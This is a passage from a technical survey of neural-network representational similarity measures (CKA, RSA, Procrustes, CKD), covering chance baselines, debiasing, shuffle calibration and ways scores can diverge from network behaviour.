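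In one case, high similarity between layers pointed to a real weakness. Kornblith and colleagues made an image network deeper by repeating its layers. Its accuracy rose from 93.9% with 10 layers to 94.8% with 18, then fell to 91.3% with 66. In the deepest network, CKA showed that more than half of the layers had representations very similar to the last one. The accuracy of linear probes stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which confirmed that these layers added little.

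### When CKA and RSA are the same measure

Machine learning researchers mostly use CKA and neuroscientists mostly use RSA, and the two usually give different numbers. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, showed that one extra step makes them identical.

RSA often uses squared distances, which one can calculate from dot products:

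$$D_{ij}=K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}.$$

The extra step is to centre the table of distances so that every row and column sums to zero. The term $K_{ii}$ is constant along row $i$ and $K_{jj}$ is constant down column $j$, so centring removes both and leaves the centred table of dot products multiplied by −2. This factor cancels in the cosine similarity between two tables, which is the sum of the products of their entries divided by the product of their norms. RSA with squared distances, centring and cosine similarity is therefore exactly linear CKA.

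Without centring, two networks can score above 0 even when their CKA is 0. Suppose one network places three inputs on a line at 1, −1 and 0, and another places them at 1, 1 and −2. The positions are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. The squared distances are 4, 1 and 1 in the first network and 0, 9 and 9 in the second, and their cosine similarity is $18/54$, or 1/3. Williams notes that no arrangement of three points in a plane brings the uncentred score below 1/3. If two of the points are far apart, the third can't be close to both, so the two lists of distances always overlap to some extent. An ordinary correlation between the two lists is −1, because it subtracts each list's overall average instead of centring the rows and columns.

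The equivalence doesn't hold for RSA with rank correlation, which Williams leaves aside as hard to analyse. The two measures can differ widely, as with the four letters, where the rank correlation is 0.5 and the CKA is 0.9999.

### What a score implies about one task

None of these formulas includes a task, but *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) showed that CKA and CCA measure how similar the outputs of two networks' best linear readouts are, averaged over tasks. A task here assigns a target number to each input, such as 1 for a fraudulent letter and −1 for an honest one. A linear readout is a weighted sum of a network's activations, used to approximate those numbers.

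The best readout depends on what one penalizes. Suppose the readout should match the target $z$ as well as possible while keeping its weights small. The best weights are then proportional to $R^\top z$, so the readout's outputs are proportional to $RR^\top z=Kz$. The other network's outputs are proportional to $K'z$, and the agreement between the two is

$$(Kz)^\top(K'z)=z^\top KK'z.$$

Harvey and colleagues average this over random tasks whose targets are uncorrelated across inputs and have equal variance. The average is $\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}K'_{ij}$, the numerator of CKA. Normalizing by each network's average agreement with itself gives CKA exactly. Penalizing the variance of the readout's outputs instead, and following the same steps, gives the average squared canonical correlation, at least for layers of equal width.

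This gives the scores a clear meaning, but an average can hide a complete failure on the task that matters. When the target is language, the bank's two models give identical readouts. When the target is fraud, model A's readout reproduces it perfectly, up to scale, but model B's best linear readout is zero for all four letters, because every weighted sum of its neurons is uncorrelated with fraud. The average is still 0.9999 because the language readouts are much larger and dominate it.

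A low score can be just as misleading. Suppose both models encode fraud in their low-variance direction, while their high-variance directions encode two unrelated features. CKA is then 0.0001, although a linear readout could detect fraud perfectly from either model's representation.

Random tasks are also an odd stand-in for real ones. Useful labels usually follow a pattern, so similar letters tend to get the same label, whereas the random targets are uncorrelated even between nearly identical letters. Harvey and colleagues mention relaxing this assumption. They also give formulas for the tasks on which two networks' readouts agree most and least. In the bank's example, these would show the gap that the average doesn't show.

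Procrustes distance has a looser connection to readouts. Harvey and colleagues proved that if it is small, after suitable normalization, the average difference between the two networks' readouts must also be small. The reverse doesn't always hold, because slight differences in many directions can add up to a large Procrustes distance while the average difference between readouts stays small. Procrustes distance is therefore the stricter test, but a small value limits only the average difference between readouts.

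Harvey and colleagues suggest that anyone interested in a specific ability fix the target and compare the readouts for that task alone. The bank would choose fraud as the target and find no agreement between its two models. Unlike CKA and the other similarity scores, this method requires labelled letters.

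## What score do unrelated representations get?

Two independent tables of random numbers can have a linear CKA of 0.95. The standard formula gives unrelated representations a positive score that depends on how many neurons and inputs they have. A raw score therefore means little without the chance baseline, which is the score a measure gives to unrelated representations.

### Why wide layers look alike

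CKA compares two tables, $K$ and $K'$, of dot products between inputs' activation vectors. Suppose each table comes from $n$ inputs and $d$ neurons, and every activation is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.

Each diagonal entry of $K$ is an input's dot product with itself. This is the sum of $d$ squares that average 1, so it is about $d$. Each off-diagonal entry is the dot product of two different inputs. This is the sum of $d$ products that are as often negative as positive, so it averages 0, and its square averages $d$.

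CKA's numerator multiplies the matching entries of the two tables and adds up the results. The $n$ diagonal products contribute about $d^2$ each, while the off-diagonal products mostly cancel. In the denominator nothing cancels, because squares are never negative, and each table's squared entries add up to about $nd^2+n^2d$. So

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d}=\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

The whole score comes from the diagonals, where each input matches itself in both networks. Hidden layers in language models often have thousands of neurons, so the effect can be large:

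| Inputs | Chance CKA, 512 neurons | Chance CKA, 4,096 neurons | Chance overlap of 10 nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.001 |

The mutual nearest-neighbour score has a much lower baseline. If two representations are unrelated, an input's $k$ nearest neighbours in the first are a random draw from the other $n-1$ inputs, so each has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of also being a neighbour in the second. The average score is therefore $k/(n-1)$, whatever the width $d$. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that researchers can keep $k$ the same in every comparison, but a model's architecture fixes $d$.

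In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, the baseline for Procrustes similarity depended on width, as it did for CKA, while the baseline for RSA with rank correlation stayed near 0. PWCCA approached its maximum once neurons outnumbered inputs.

Width also inflates the score of representations that really are related. Gröger and colleagues proved that with a fixed number of inputs, raw CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider, however weak the real similarity. For evenly spread Gaussian data, the same arithmetic as above gives

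$$\text{raw CKA}\approx c+(1-c)\,s,\qquad c=\frac{d}{n+d},$$

where $s$ is the CKA one would get with unlimited inputs. With 200 inputs and 4,096 neurons, representations with a true similarity of 0.25 score about 0.965, and unrelated ones score about 0.953. The entire range from unrelated to identical takes up less than the top twentieth of the scale.

These figures assume that variance is spread evenly over all directions. In real networks a few directions usually dominate, which lowers the baseline. If the variances along the principal directions are $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$, one can replace $d$ in the formula with an effective number of dimensions,

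$$D=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

This equals $d$ when all the variances are equal. For the bank's models, with variances of 100 and 1, it is only 1.02. A layer with thousands of neurons may therefore have a much lower baseline than the table suggests, but its width alone is not enough to tell.

### Searching many layers for the best match

Researchers often don't know which layer of one model should correspond to which layer of another, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 such pairs between them. Even if the models are unrelated, the highest of those scores will be above the typical chance score.

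Suppose the scores of unrelated layers follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of four independent scores averages about 0.32, and the highest of 1,024 averages about 0.365. Neighbouring layers tend to be alike, so the 1,024 scores aren't independent and the true increase is smaller. But deeper models still produce more scores to pick the highest from, and they also tend to be wider, so both effects raise their scores.

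Gröger and colleagues demonstrated this with pairs of artificial models whose layers were all unrelated random matrices. The highest raw CKA between layers was greater for models with 128 layers than for models with two. For CKA, though, this effect is probably much smaller than the effect of width, because with 1,000 inputs the chance CKA of random Gaussian matrices has a standard deviation of about 0.001 or less. Searching for the highest-scoring pair of layers may matter more in real networks, because their layers differ in effective dimension and the search favours the pairs with the highest baselines.

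### Debiased CKA

Since the inflation comes from the diagonals, the usual correction removes them. Researchers set the diagonal of each table to zero before centring it, and adjust the centring to allow for the missing entries. If $a_{ij}$ are the entries of such a table, the centred entries for $i\ne j$ are

$$\tilde a_{ij}=a_{ij}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l}a_{il}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k}a_{kj}+\frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,l}a_{kl},$$

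and the diagonal stays at zero. They then apply the usual CKA formula to the two corrected tables. Unrelated representations now score about 0 on average, and some score slightly below 0.

Kornblith and colleagues described this correction in an updated version of the paper that made CKA popular, but researchers kept publishing uncorrected scores. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) showed why uncorrected scores are a particular problem in neuroscience, where a recording may cover a thousand points in the brain but only a few hundred pictures.

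When two representations have different widths, $d_1$ and $d_2$, the approximation that Murphy and colleagues cite becomes

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\sqrt{\frac{d_1}{d_1+n+1}}\,\sqrt{\frac{d_2}{d_2+n+1}}.$$

Suppose a researcher uses 720 pictures to compare 500 measurements from a brain region with two layers of a network, one with 1,000 neurons and the other with 100,000. If everything is random and evenly spread, the narrow layer scores about 0.49 and the wide one about 0.64. The researcher might conclude that the wide layer is more like the brain region, although neither layer is related to it.

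Murphy and colleagues looked for this problem in real recordings. They used functional MRI scans of three people viewing pictures of 720 kinds of object, and magnetic recordings (MEG) of three people viewing pictures of 1,854 kinds. Using one picture of each kind, they compared the recordings with the responses of two image networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, under three conditions. In the first, they paired each brain response with the network's response to the same picture. In the second, they shuffled the brain responses so that the pictures no longer matched. In the third, they replaced the brain data with random numbers.

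Raw CKA was high for random numbers. It rose from the networks' early layers to their later ones with both real and shuffled brain data. Matching the pictures correctly added a little to the MRI scores and nothing to the MEG scores. Without the shuffled data, a researcher could have taken the rise as evidence that later layers are more like the brain.

Debiased CKA was about 0 for random and shuffled data. It was positive but small for correctly matched MRI data, where, as in earlier research, early visual areas resembled the network's early layers and later areas resembled its later ones. It showed no similarity in the MEG data, but some may still exist, since Murphy and colleagues tried only one way of cleaning up these noisy recordings.

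Murphy and colleagues suggest that raw CKA responds partly to a general structure in brain data, because shuffled brain data scored differently from random numbers. A simpler explanation is that the two differ in their effective number of dimensions. The average score over all possible shuffles depends only on how the variance in each representation is spread across dimensions. Nearby points in the brain respond alike, so real recordings have fewer effective dimensions than random numbers, and therefore a lower baseline. They also tried random numbers with the same mean and standard deviation as each brain measurement, which made no difference. This fits the simpler explanation, because these numbers didn't reproduce the correlations between measurements.

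### Calibrating a score by shuffling

The debiasing formula works only for CKA. Gröger and colleagues turned the shuffled condition into a general method that estimates a baseline for any similarity measure:

1. Compute the score $s$ for the two representations, with each row of one matched to the same input's row in the other.
2. Shuffle the rows of one representation and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
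3. Put the original score and the shuffled scores in one list and sort it. The threshold $\tau$ is the score 95% of the way up. With 399 shuffles the list has 400 scores, and $\tau$ is the 380th smallest.
4. Rescale the original score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

Shuffling destroys only the information about which rows belong to the same input, leaving each representation's width and spread of variance unchanged. The shuffled scores are therefore what the measure gives when there is no real correspondence. In the example with 200 inputs and 4,096 neurons, the threshold would be about 0.954. Rescaled against this threshold, a raw score of 0.965 becomes about 0.24, close to the true similarity of 0.25.

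The list also gives a p-value, which is the share of its scores that are at least as high as the original score, counting the original itself. If the representations are unrelated, the calibrated score is above 0 at most 5% of the time.

Shuffling the bank's four letters shows that a high score can be meaningless. Four rows can be paired with four rows in only 24 ways. In eight of these, either every letter is paired with one in the same language or every letter is paired with one in the other language. All eight give a linear CKA of at least 0.9999. A third of the possible pairings therefore score as high as the correct one, so with four letters even 0.9999 is no evidence that the models are related.

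When researchers report the best match among many layers, they have to calibrate that highest score. They apply the same shuffle to every layer of one model, recompute the score for every pair of layers, and keep the highest. They repeat this many times and set the threshold from the highest scores they collected. Gröger and colleagues showed that calibrating each pair separately and then choosing the best one leaves some of the inflation in place. The extra computation is modest. Comparing two whole models with 200 shuffles took a few seconds on an old graphics card.

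In their simulations, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA, which is reassuring because the two corrections work very differently. When they reanalysed language and vision models, calibration changed some earlier conclusions about whether stronger models become more alike.

The guarantee holds only if the inputs are interchangeable when the representations are unrelated. Suppose a researcher uses ten photos of each of 100 objects. Photos of the same object are alike, so the data contains far fewer than 1,000 independent examples, and freely shuffling the photos makes the threshold too low. In such cases, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricting the shuffles, for instance by keeping each object's photos together.

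### A distance with an unbiased estimator

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) note in *Centered Kernel Distance* that shuffling can't correct every bias from sampling. Researchers want to know how similar two systems are over all the inputs and neurons they might have sampled, but a shuffle uses only the ones they did sample. One such bias occurs in brain experiments, where Kang and colleagues found that recording few neurons makes CKA too low, the opposite of width inflation. They correct the low scores by assuming that the variances of the whole population follow a power law.

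Debiased CKA still has some bias, because CKA divides one estimated quantity by others, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Xiong and colleagues show that CKA has no unbiased estimator, meaning that no formula applied to a finite sample gives the true value on average in every case. The same is true of squared Procrustes distance.

They therefore study the centred kernel distance (CKD), which uses the same tables as CKA but subtracts instead of dividing. Let $\bar k(u,u')$ be the centred dot product of inputs $u$ and $u'$ in one system, averaged over its neurons, and let $\bar h(u,u')$ be the same for the other. Then

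$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=\mathbb{E}_{u,u'}\!\left[\big(\bar k(u,u')-\bar h(u,u')\big)^2\right].$$

The squared distance has an unbiased estimator. Like debiased CKA, it leaves out every term that compares an input with itself, but it also leaves out every term that compares a neuron with itself.

Xiong and colleagues also worked out how quickly the error shrinks. With $M$ inputs and $N_X$ and $N_Y$ neurons, the variance of the estimate is at most proportional to

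$$\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\epsilon+\epsilon^2,\qquad \epsilon=\frac1M+\frac1{N_X}+\frac1{N_Y}.$$

Suppose a laboratory shows 1,000 pictures to two animals and records 50 neurons from each, so $\epsilon$ is 0.041. Doubling the number of pictures reduces $\epsilon$ only to 0.0405, while doubling the number of neurons reduces it to 0.021. Xiong and colleagues therefore advise keeping the numbers of inputs and neurons roughly equal, apart from differences in cost. The rate doesn't get worse for complicated inputs such as natural photos.

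However, CKD depends on the overall size of the activations. Doubling all of one network's activations quadruples its dot products and changes the distance, even though the arrangement of the inputs stays the same. CKD also has no fixed upper limit, so a value of 3 can't be interpreted by itself. Xiong and colleagues claim only that researchers can estimate CKD well from small samples, not that it is a better measure in general.

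### Tests of where a model came from

Raw CKA's baseline matters for tests of descent such as *REEF*, which uses 200 prompts, far fewer than the number of neurons in a typical layer. Tang and colleagues generated unrelated random matrices with $n = 200$ rows and $d = 8{,}192$ columns and found a raw CKA of 0.976, as $d/(n+d)$ predicts. Debiasing reduced it to 0.001.

The result was different for real language models. Tang and colleagues applied *REEF*'s procedure to the base and instruction-trained versions of seven models, including some from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They counted two versions of the same model as related and all other pairs as unrelated.

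| Average CKA | Raw | Debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated pairs | 0.718 | 0.646 |
| Related pairs | 0.843 | 0.801 |

Debiasing lowered the average for unrelated pairs by only 0.07, so most of their similarity was real. The averages imply a chance baseline of roughly 0.2, as if the activations had about 50 equally strong directions instead of thousands. *REEF* treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that models are unrelated, but every unrelated pair had a raw score above 0.5. Even after debiasing, the base Qwen3-1.7B was more similar to the base Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than to its own instruction-trained version (0.674).

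To find out where this similarity comes from, Tang and colleagues replaced all the weights in one version of each of the seven models with random ones. The average debiased CKA between the models fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Training therefore accounts for part of the similarity, perhaps because the models learn from similar text with similar objectives. But much of it remains without training. The random networks still process the same prompts through similar architectures, so prompts with similar wording may get similar activations in all of them.

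Tang and colleagues propose a rival method that compares how representations change from layer to layer, so they have an interest in showing *REEF*'s weaknesses. Seven models is also a small sample. But a few clear counterexamples are enough to show that a high CKA, even a debiased one, doesn't establish common descent.

### What passing the test means

The networks with random weights also show the limits of any correction for chance. They can't answer a question or complete a sentence, yet their debiased similarity averages 0.46. A calibrated test shows only whether two representations are related at all, and representations from systems that process the same inputs nearly always are. When Gröger and colleagues compared language models reading captions with vision models viewing the matching images, all 204 pairs passed the test, most of them with the smallest p-value that 500 shuffles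 can give.

The size of a calibrated score doesn't measure ability either. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that representational similarity has no true scale, so no cutoff score can establish that two models are equally good. If the bank repeated its comparison with 400 letters in the same pattern, shuffled pairings would score about 0.003 on average, and the calibrated CKA would stay at about 0.9999. The two models would clearly be related, but the relation would still involve only language and not fraud.

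## Can a similarity score be moved without changing what the network does?

Researchers have altered representations so that linear CKA falls almost to 0 while the network keeps giving the same answers. Linear CKA can also come close to 1 for data that lacks the information a task depends on.

### Moving some of the inputs

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a theorem about one simple alteration. Copy a layer's centred activations, and in the copy shift some of the inputs by a distance $c$, all in the same direction. The other inputs, a share $\rho$ of the total, stay where they are. As $c$ grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

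$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|m\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}.$$

Here $m$ is the average activation vector of the inputs that stay, $\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2$ is the average squared length of all the original activation vectors, and $D$ is the effective number of dimensions used earlier for chance baselines.

After a very long shift, the copy's activations form two clumps, and the differences within each clump are negligible compared with the gap between them. CKA then measures only how distinct the same two groups were in the original. If their average activations were nearly the same, $m$ and the score are both close to zero. The first factor accounts for the sizes of the groups. The last factor comes from CKA's denominator, which is smaller when the original variance is spread over many directions.

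The formula gives the same result whichever group moves, because after centring only the gap between them counts. For a single outlier, one can therefore set $\rho$ to $1/n$ and let $m$ be the outlier's own original activation vector. With 10,000 inputs, 100 effective dimensions and an outlier whose original vector had a typical length, the limit is

$$\frac{1}{9{,}999}\times1\times\sqrt{100}\approx0.001.$$

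The other 9,999 inputs haven't moved at all.

The outlier has to go a long way, though. Suppose the original variance covers 100 directions evenly and the outlier moves in a new direction, along which nothing varied before:

| Distance moved (multiples of the typical length) | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.11 |

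Procrustes similarity is less affected but can still change. CCA wouldn't change in this example, because it would still find all 100 original directions in the copy.

When many inputs move together, a much smaller shift is enough to lower CKA. Shifting a random half of the 10,000 inputs by twice the typical length reduces it to about 0.10. Davari and colleagues ran a similar test with 20,000 artificial points that filled two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions. They moved one cube away from the other, which left all the distances within each cube unchanged. CKA soon dropped below 0.2, and its formula gives a limit of about 0.11 as the cubes move further apart. A nonlinear version of CKA also dropped, except when its kernel was so narrow that only very close neighbours counted.

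### Why the outputs can stay the same

If the next layer has weights $W$, then for an input shifted by $c$ along the direction $v$ it receives

$$(x+cv)W = xW + c\,vW.$$

If $vW=0$, the next layer receives the same input as before, however large $c$ is. Such directions are common where a network narrows. If a layer of 512 neurons feeds into ten outputs, at least 502 independent directions have no effect on the outputs.

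A shift can leave a linear classifier's decisions unchanged for the same reason. The classifier assigns an input to a class by whether the weighted sum $w\cdot x$ is above some threshold. If $w\cdot v=0$, a shift along $v$ doesn't change this sum, so every input stays on the same side of the boundary and at the same distance from it. The margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest inputs, therefore stays the same too. This matters because wide margins tend to go with better performance on new data.

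Davari and colleagues tested this on the last hidden layer of an image network trained on CIFAR-10. They found linear boundaries separating the ten classes with about 91% accuracy, then shifted the activations of one class at a time without crossing those boundaries. CKA fell quickly towards 0, although one linear classifier could still classify both the original and shifted activations with over 90% accuracy. Shifting a single image's activations also lowered CKA, but they had to be moved much farther.

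Rescaling individual neurons can also change the score without changing the network's outputs, as long as the next layer's weights compensate. If the bank multiplied the activations of model A's fraud neuron by 100, the CKA between the original and rescaled models would be about 0.02. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) applied this kind of rescaling, which provably leaves the outputs unchanged, to large pretrained image networks. Eight similarity measures returned a value, and none of them showed the original and rescaled networks to be equivalent. CCA would have, because invertible linear changes don't affect it.

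### Training a network towards a chosen score

Researchers often compare architectures using CKA maps, which are tables of the CKA between every pair of layers in a network. In another experiment, Davari and colleagues used training to change a network's CKA map. They took a trained network with 85.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and trained it for 30 more passes through the data, with one penalty for departing from its original outputs and another for departing from a target map. They reduced the weight of the map penalty whenever accuracy on validation images fell too far.

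| Target for the CKA map | Accuracy, linear CKA | Accuracy, nonlinear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| All layers as different as possible | 85.4% | 84.3% |

They also produced maps that resembled a Christmas tree, a carrot and a goblin, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. The altered networks were also nearly as accurate as the original on images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. The original averaged 66.0% on these images, and the three networks trained with linear CKA averaged between 65.5% and 66.0%.

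Changing the map sometimes lowered accuracy. In a vision transformer, making all the layers as different as possible reduced it from 88.7% to 85.2%. Two networks with equal accuracy can also give different answers, as the flips in compressed models show. So these experiments show only that overall accuracy can survive a large change in CKA, whereas the shifts and rescalings above keep every output the same.

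Davari and colleagues plotted the activations of the network whose layers they had made similar, and saw that those for part of one class had moved far away from those for all the other images. Training had produced the change that the theorem describes, although nobody had specified it.

### A few images that dominate large networks

Something similar can happen unintentionally. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, computed CKA maps for image networks of different widths and depths. In the largest networks, a long run of layers had very similar representations, which appeared as a bright block on the map. A single principal direction explained most of the variance in these layers, and the images fell in almost the same order along it from one layer to the next. Smaller networks also developed the block when trained on less data. But when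 two large networks differed only in their random starting weights, CKA between their blocks was very low.

*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traces the block structure to a small group of images that produce unusually large activations. These images had blue backgrounds for one network and white backgrounds for another with the same architecture but a different random start. Plain blue images activated the first network even more strongly than the photos did, while plain white images activated it much less.

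A small fraction of the images can determine the CKA score. Suppose 1% of the images have activations 30 times as long as the rest, all pointing the same way. Variance depends on squared length, so this 1% contributes about nine times as much variance as the other 99% together. If a different 1% dominates in a second network, CKA between the two networks is close to 0, even if they arrange all the remaining images identically.

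Nguyen and colleagues confirmed the explanation by recomputing the maps without the dominant images. Leaving out the most dominant 10% of images removed the block in all three networks they examined, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough. Leaving out dominant images also removed the block under nonlinear versions of CKA, some of which had shown much weaker blocks.

The networks could perform well without the block. Nguyen and colleagues trained some networks with a penalty on any layer in which the first principal direction explained more than 20% of the variance. The block disappeared, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. With the penalty, accuracy went from 94.3% to 94.4% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, and from 74.1% to 75.1% for a 218-layer network on CIFAR-100. They caution that the penalty may have affected accuracy in other ways. The penalty also made networks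 from different random starts more alike.

High CKA between the layers of one network was a sign of redundancy, as in the very deep network that Kornblith and colleagues tested. Nguyen and colleagues could delete some of these similar layers with little loss of accuracy. Low CKA between two networks was more misleading, because it could mean only that one network responded strongly to blue backgrounds and the other to white ones.

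### High scores without the relevant information

Davari and colleagues also compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10 with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. CKA between their early layers was fairly high, even though the filters in those layers looked completely different and linear probes showed that the features weren't equally useful for recognizing objects. The researchers used a debiased estimate of CKA, so the width of the layers doesn't explain the high scores. A likelier reason is that early layers have changed the image little, so even random weights preserve much of the similarity between images.

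Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, looked for the causes of high scores more systematically. They started with a table of random numbers and adjusted it step by step to make it more similar to electrode recordings from monkeys' brains. Along the way, they trained a linear decoder on the adjusted numbers to test whether it could recover facts about the task, such as whether the monkey was attending to colour or motion, or which direction it was reaching in. For each measure, they noted the score at which the decoder recovered 90% of the task information in the real recording.

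This threshold varied widely across measures and recordings. On a recording from the prefrontal cortex, it ranged from below 0.5 for one measure to almost 1 for another. For angular Procrustes, it was about 0.5 on that recording but more than 0.8 on a recording from the frontal eye field, a region involved in eye movements. On the second recording, CKA and ordinary linear regression gave scores close to 1 while the decoder still did worse than on the real data.

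Some of the variation between measures comes only from their units. Angular Procrustes is $1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arccos s$, where $s$ is the normalized Procrustes similarity, so its scores of 0.5 and 0.8 correspond to $s=0.71$ and $s=0.95$. But units can't explain why the same measure has different thresholds on different recordings, which means that no single number can serve as a good score everywhere.

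The synthetic data matched the recordings' highest-variance directions first. By the time it matched the lower-variance directions, which often carried task information, CKA was much closer to its maximum than angular Procrustes was. Cloos and colleagues attribute this to CKA squaring the variances. When they replaced one principal direction of a recording with noise of equal variance, CKA fell by roughly that direction's share of the summed squared variances, while Procrustes similarity fell by its share of the summed variances. With variances of 50, 30, 10 and 10, losing one of the two weakest directions lowers CKA to 0.97, Procrustes similarity to 0.90 and angular Procrustes to 0.71. CKA would fall only this slightly even if the monkey's choice depended on the lost direction.

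Cloos and colleagues also adjusted synthetic data towards chosen pairs of scores to see which combinations were possible. On the frontal eye field recording, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but data with a high CKA could have a wide range of Procrustes scores. They acknowledge that the order in which the data picked up each direction may partly reflect the optimization method. The synthetic data also didn't come from any network, but when they compared the two recordings with recurrent networks trained on the monkeys' tasks, different measures ranked the networks differently.

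Raising a score through training doesn't necessarily produce the similarity people want either. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) describes training that rewarded high CKA between representations of different people's brain activity, to make them more alike. CKA rose on the training batches. But on held-out data, as the weight of the reward increased from 0 to 30, agreement between people measured by RSA fell from 0.153 to 0.135, and classification accuracy fell from 24.8% to 23.6%.

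### Does ordinary training produce such cases?

One reasonable objection is that most of these examples are artificial. Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter the changes they studied, and that they don't mean to cast doubt on CKA in general. Ordinary training also discourages the most extreme changes. Many training procedures penalize large weights, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 would normally greatly increase the penalty.

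*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) argues more generally that a hard task has few efficient solutions, so networks that solve it must be alike and the choice of similarity measure matters little. One of its theorems covers two networks whose activations match exactly at two neighbouring layers, up to a linear transformation and a constant shift. If the first of these layers has $d$ neurons and the task can't be solved with fewer than $k$ of them active, then at least a share $k/d$ of the neurons in one network must have individual counterparts in the other. In a layer of 512 neurons, the guaranteed share is 78% if the task needs 400 of them, but only about 10% if it needs 50.

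The theorem is most informative about networks with little spare capacity, but the block pattern appears in networks that are large for their training data. Even where the theorem applies fully, it doesn't guarantee a high CKA. For the common type of neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs, two neurons count as a match even if one's activations are 100 times larger, and this kind of rescaling can bring CKA close to 0.

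The block pattern is the best evidence that ordinary training can distort CKA, but it is less clear how often this happens. Nguyen and colleagues mainly studied large networks trained on small image datasets, and they note that language models trained on much larger and more varied data need separate study. Common practices such as varying the colours of training images, or starting from a pretrained network, weakened the pattern.

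Deliberate changes are a bigger risk when someone benefits from a particular score. A developer who wants to hide that a model is a copy could rescale its neurons before publishing it, and a CKA-based test for copying might miss it. Davari and colleagues advise particular caution with published models whose training history is unknown. They recommend using several measures and plotting the activations. Another check that takes little compute is to recompute the score without the inputs that have the largest activations. This can miss a moderate shift of half the data, because no small group of inputs would stand out.

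## Do equal outputs mean equal representations, or the reverse?

Equal outputs do not in general imply equal representations, or the reverse. Shifting or rescaling activations can bring linear CKA close to 0 without changing any output, and two networks with identical hidden representations can produce unrelated outputs. Networks small enough to work through by hand show both cases, and also suggest why similar outputs and similar representations often occur together after ordinary training.

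### Two-layer linear networks

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed networks of the form

$$\hat y = W_2W_1x.$$

In a two-layer linear network, $W_1$ turns the input $x$ into hidden activations $h=W_1x$, and $W_2$ turns those into the output. A single matrix could compute the same output, but the two-layer network has a hidden representation to study. It is also simple enough that we can describe mathematically every optimal set of weights for a task.

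Suppose the bank describes each letter with two numbers: $x_1$ is 1 for a fraudulent letter and −1 for an honest one, and $x_2$ is 1 for a long letter and −1 for a short one. It wants the output to equal $x_1$. Here are three networks with two hidden neurons each:

| Network | $W_1$ | $W_2$ | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}$ | $(x_1,\ 0)$ | $x_1$ (fraud) |
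| 2 | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}$ | $(x_1,\ 10x_2)$ | $x_1$ (fraud) |
| 3 | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}0&0.1\end{pmatrix}$ | $(x_1,\ 10x_2)$ | $x_2$ (length) |

Networks 1 and 2 give the same output for every input, but linear CKA between their hidden layers is 0.01, because letter length accounts for 99% of the variance in network 2's hidden layer and none in network 1's. Networks 2 and 3 have identical hidden layers, so every measure that compares hidden layers gives them a perfect score. But network 3 outputs whether a letter is long, so it detects fraud no better than chance.

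Braun and colleagues derived a formula for all the optimal solutions. The hidden layer can hold the relevant information in any invertible mixture. It can also hold irrelevant information in almost any form, as long as the output weights ignore it or cancel it. As a demonstration, they took a network that places items in a hierarchy and chose weights that arranged the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant. The network still solved its task perfectly.

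### Why noise in the weights narrows the choice

Networks 1 and 2 stop being interchangeable if their weights are slightly unreliable. Suppose every weight is off by an independent random amount with variance $\sigma^2$. For a network with hidden activations $(ax_1,\ bx_2)$ and output weights $(1/a,\ 0)$, the average squared error is

$$\sigma^2\left(a^2+b^2+\frac{2}{a^2}\right)+4\sigma^4.$$

Large hidden activations magnify errors in $W_2$, which produces the terms $a^2$ and $b^2$. Large output weights magnify errors in $W_1$, which produces the term $2/a^2$. With $\sigma=0.1$, the error is about 0.03 for network 1 and about 1.03 for network 2, so network 2 does slightly worse than always answering 0.

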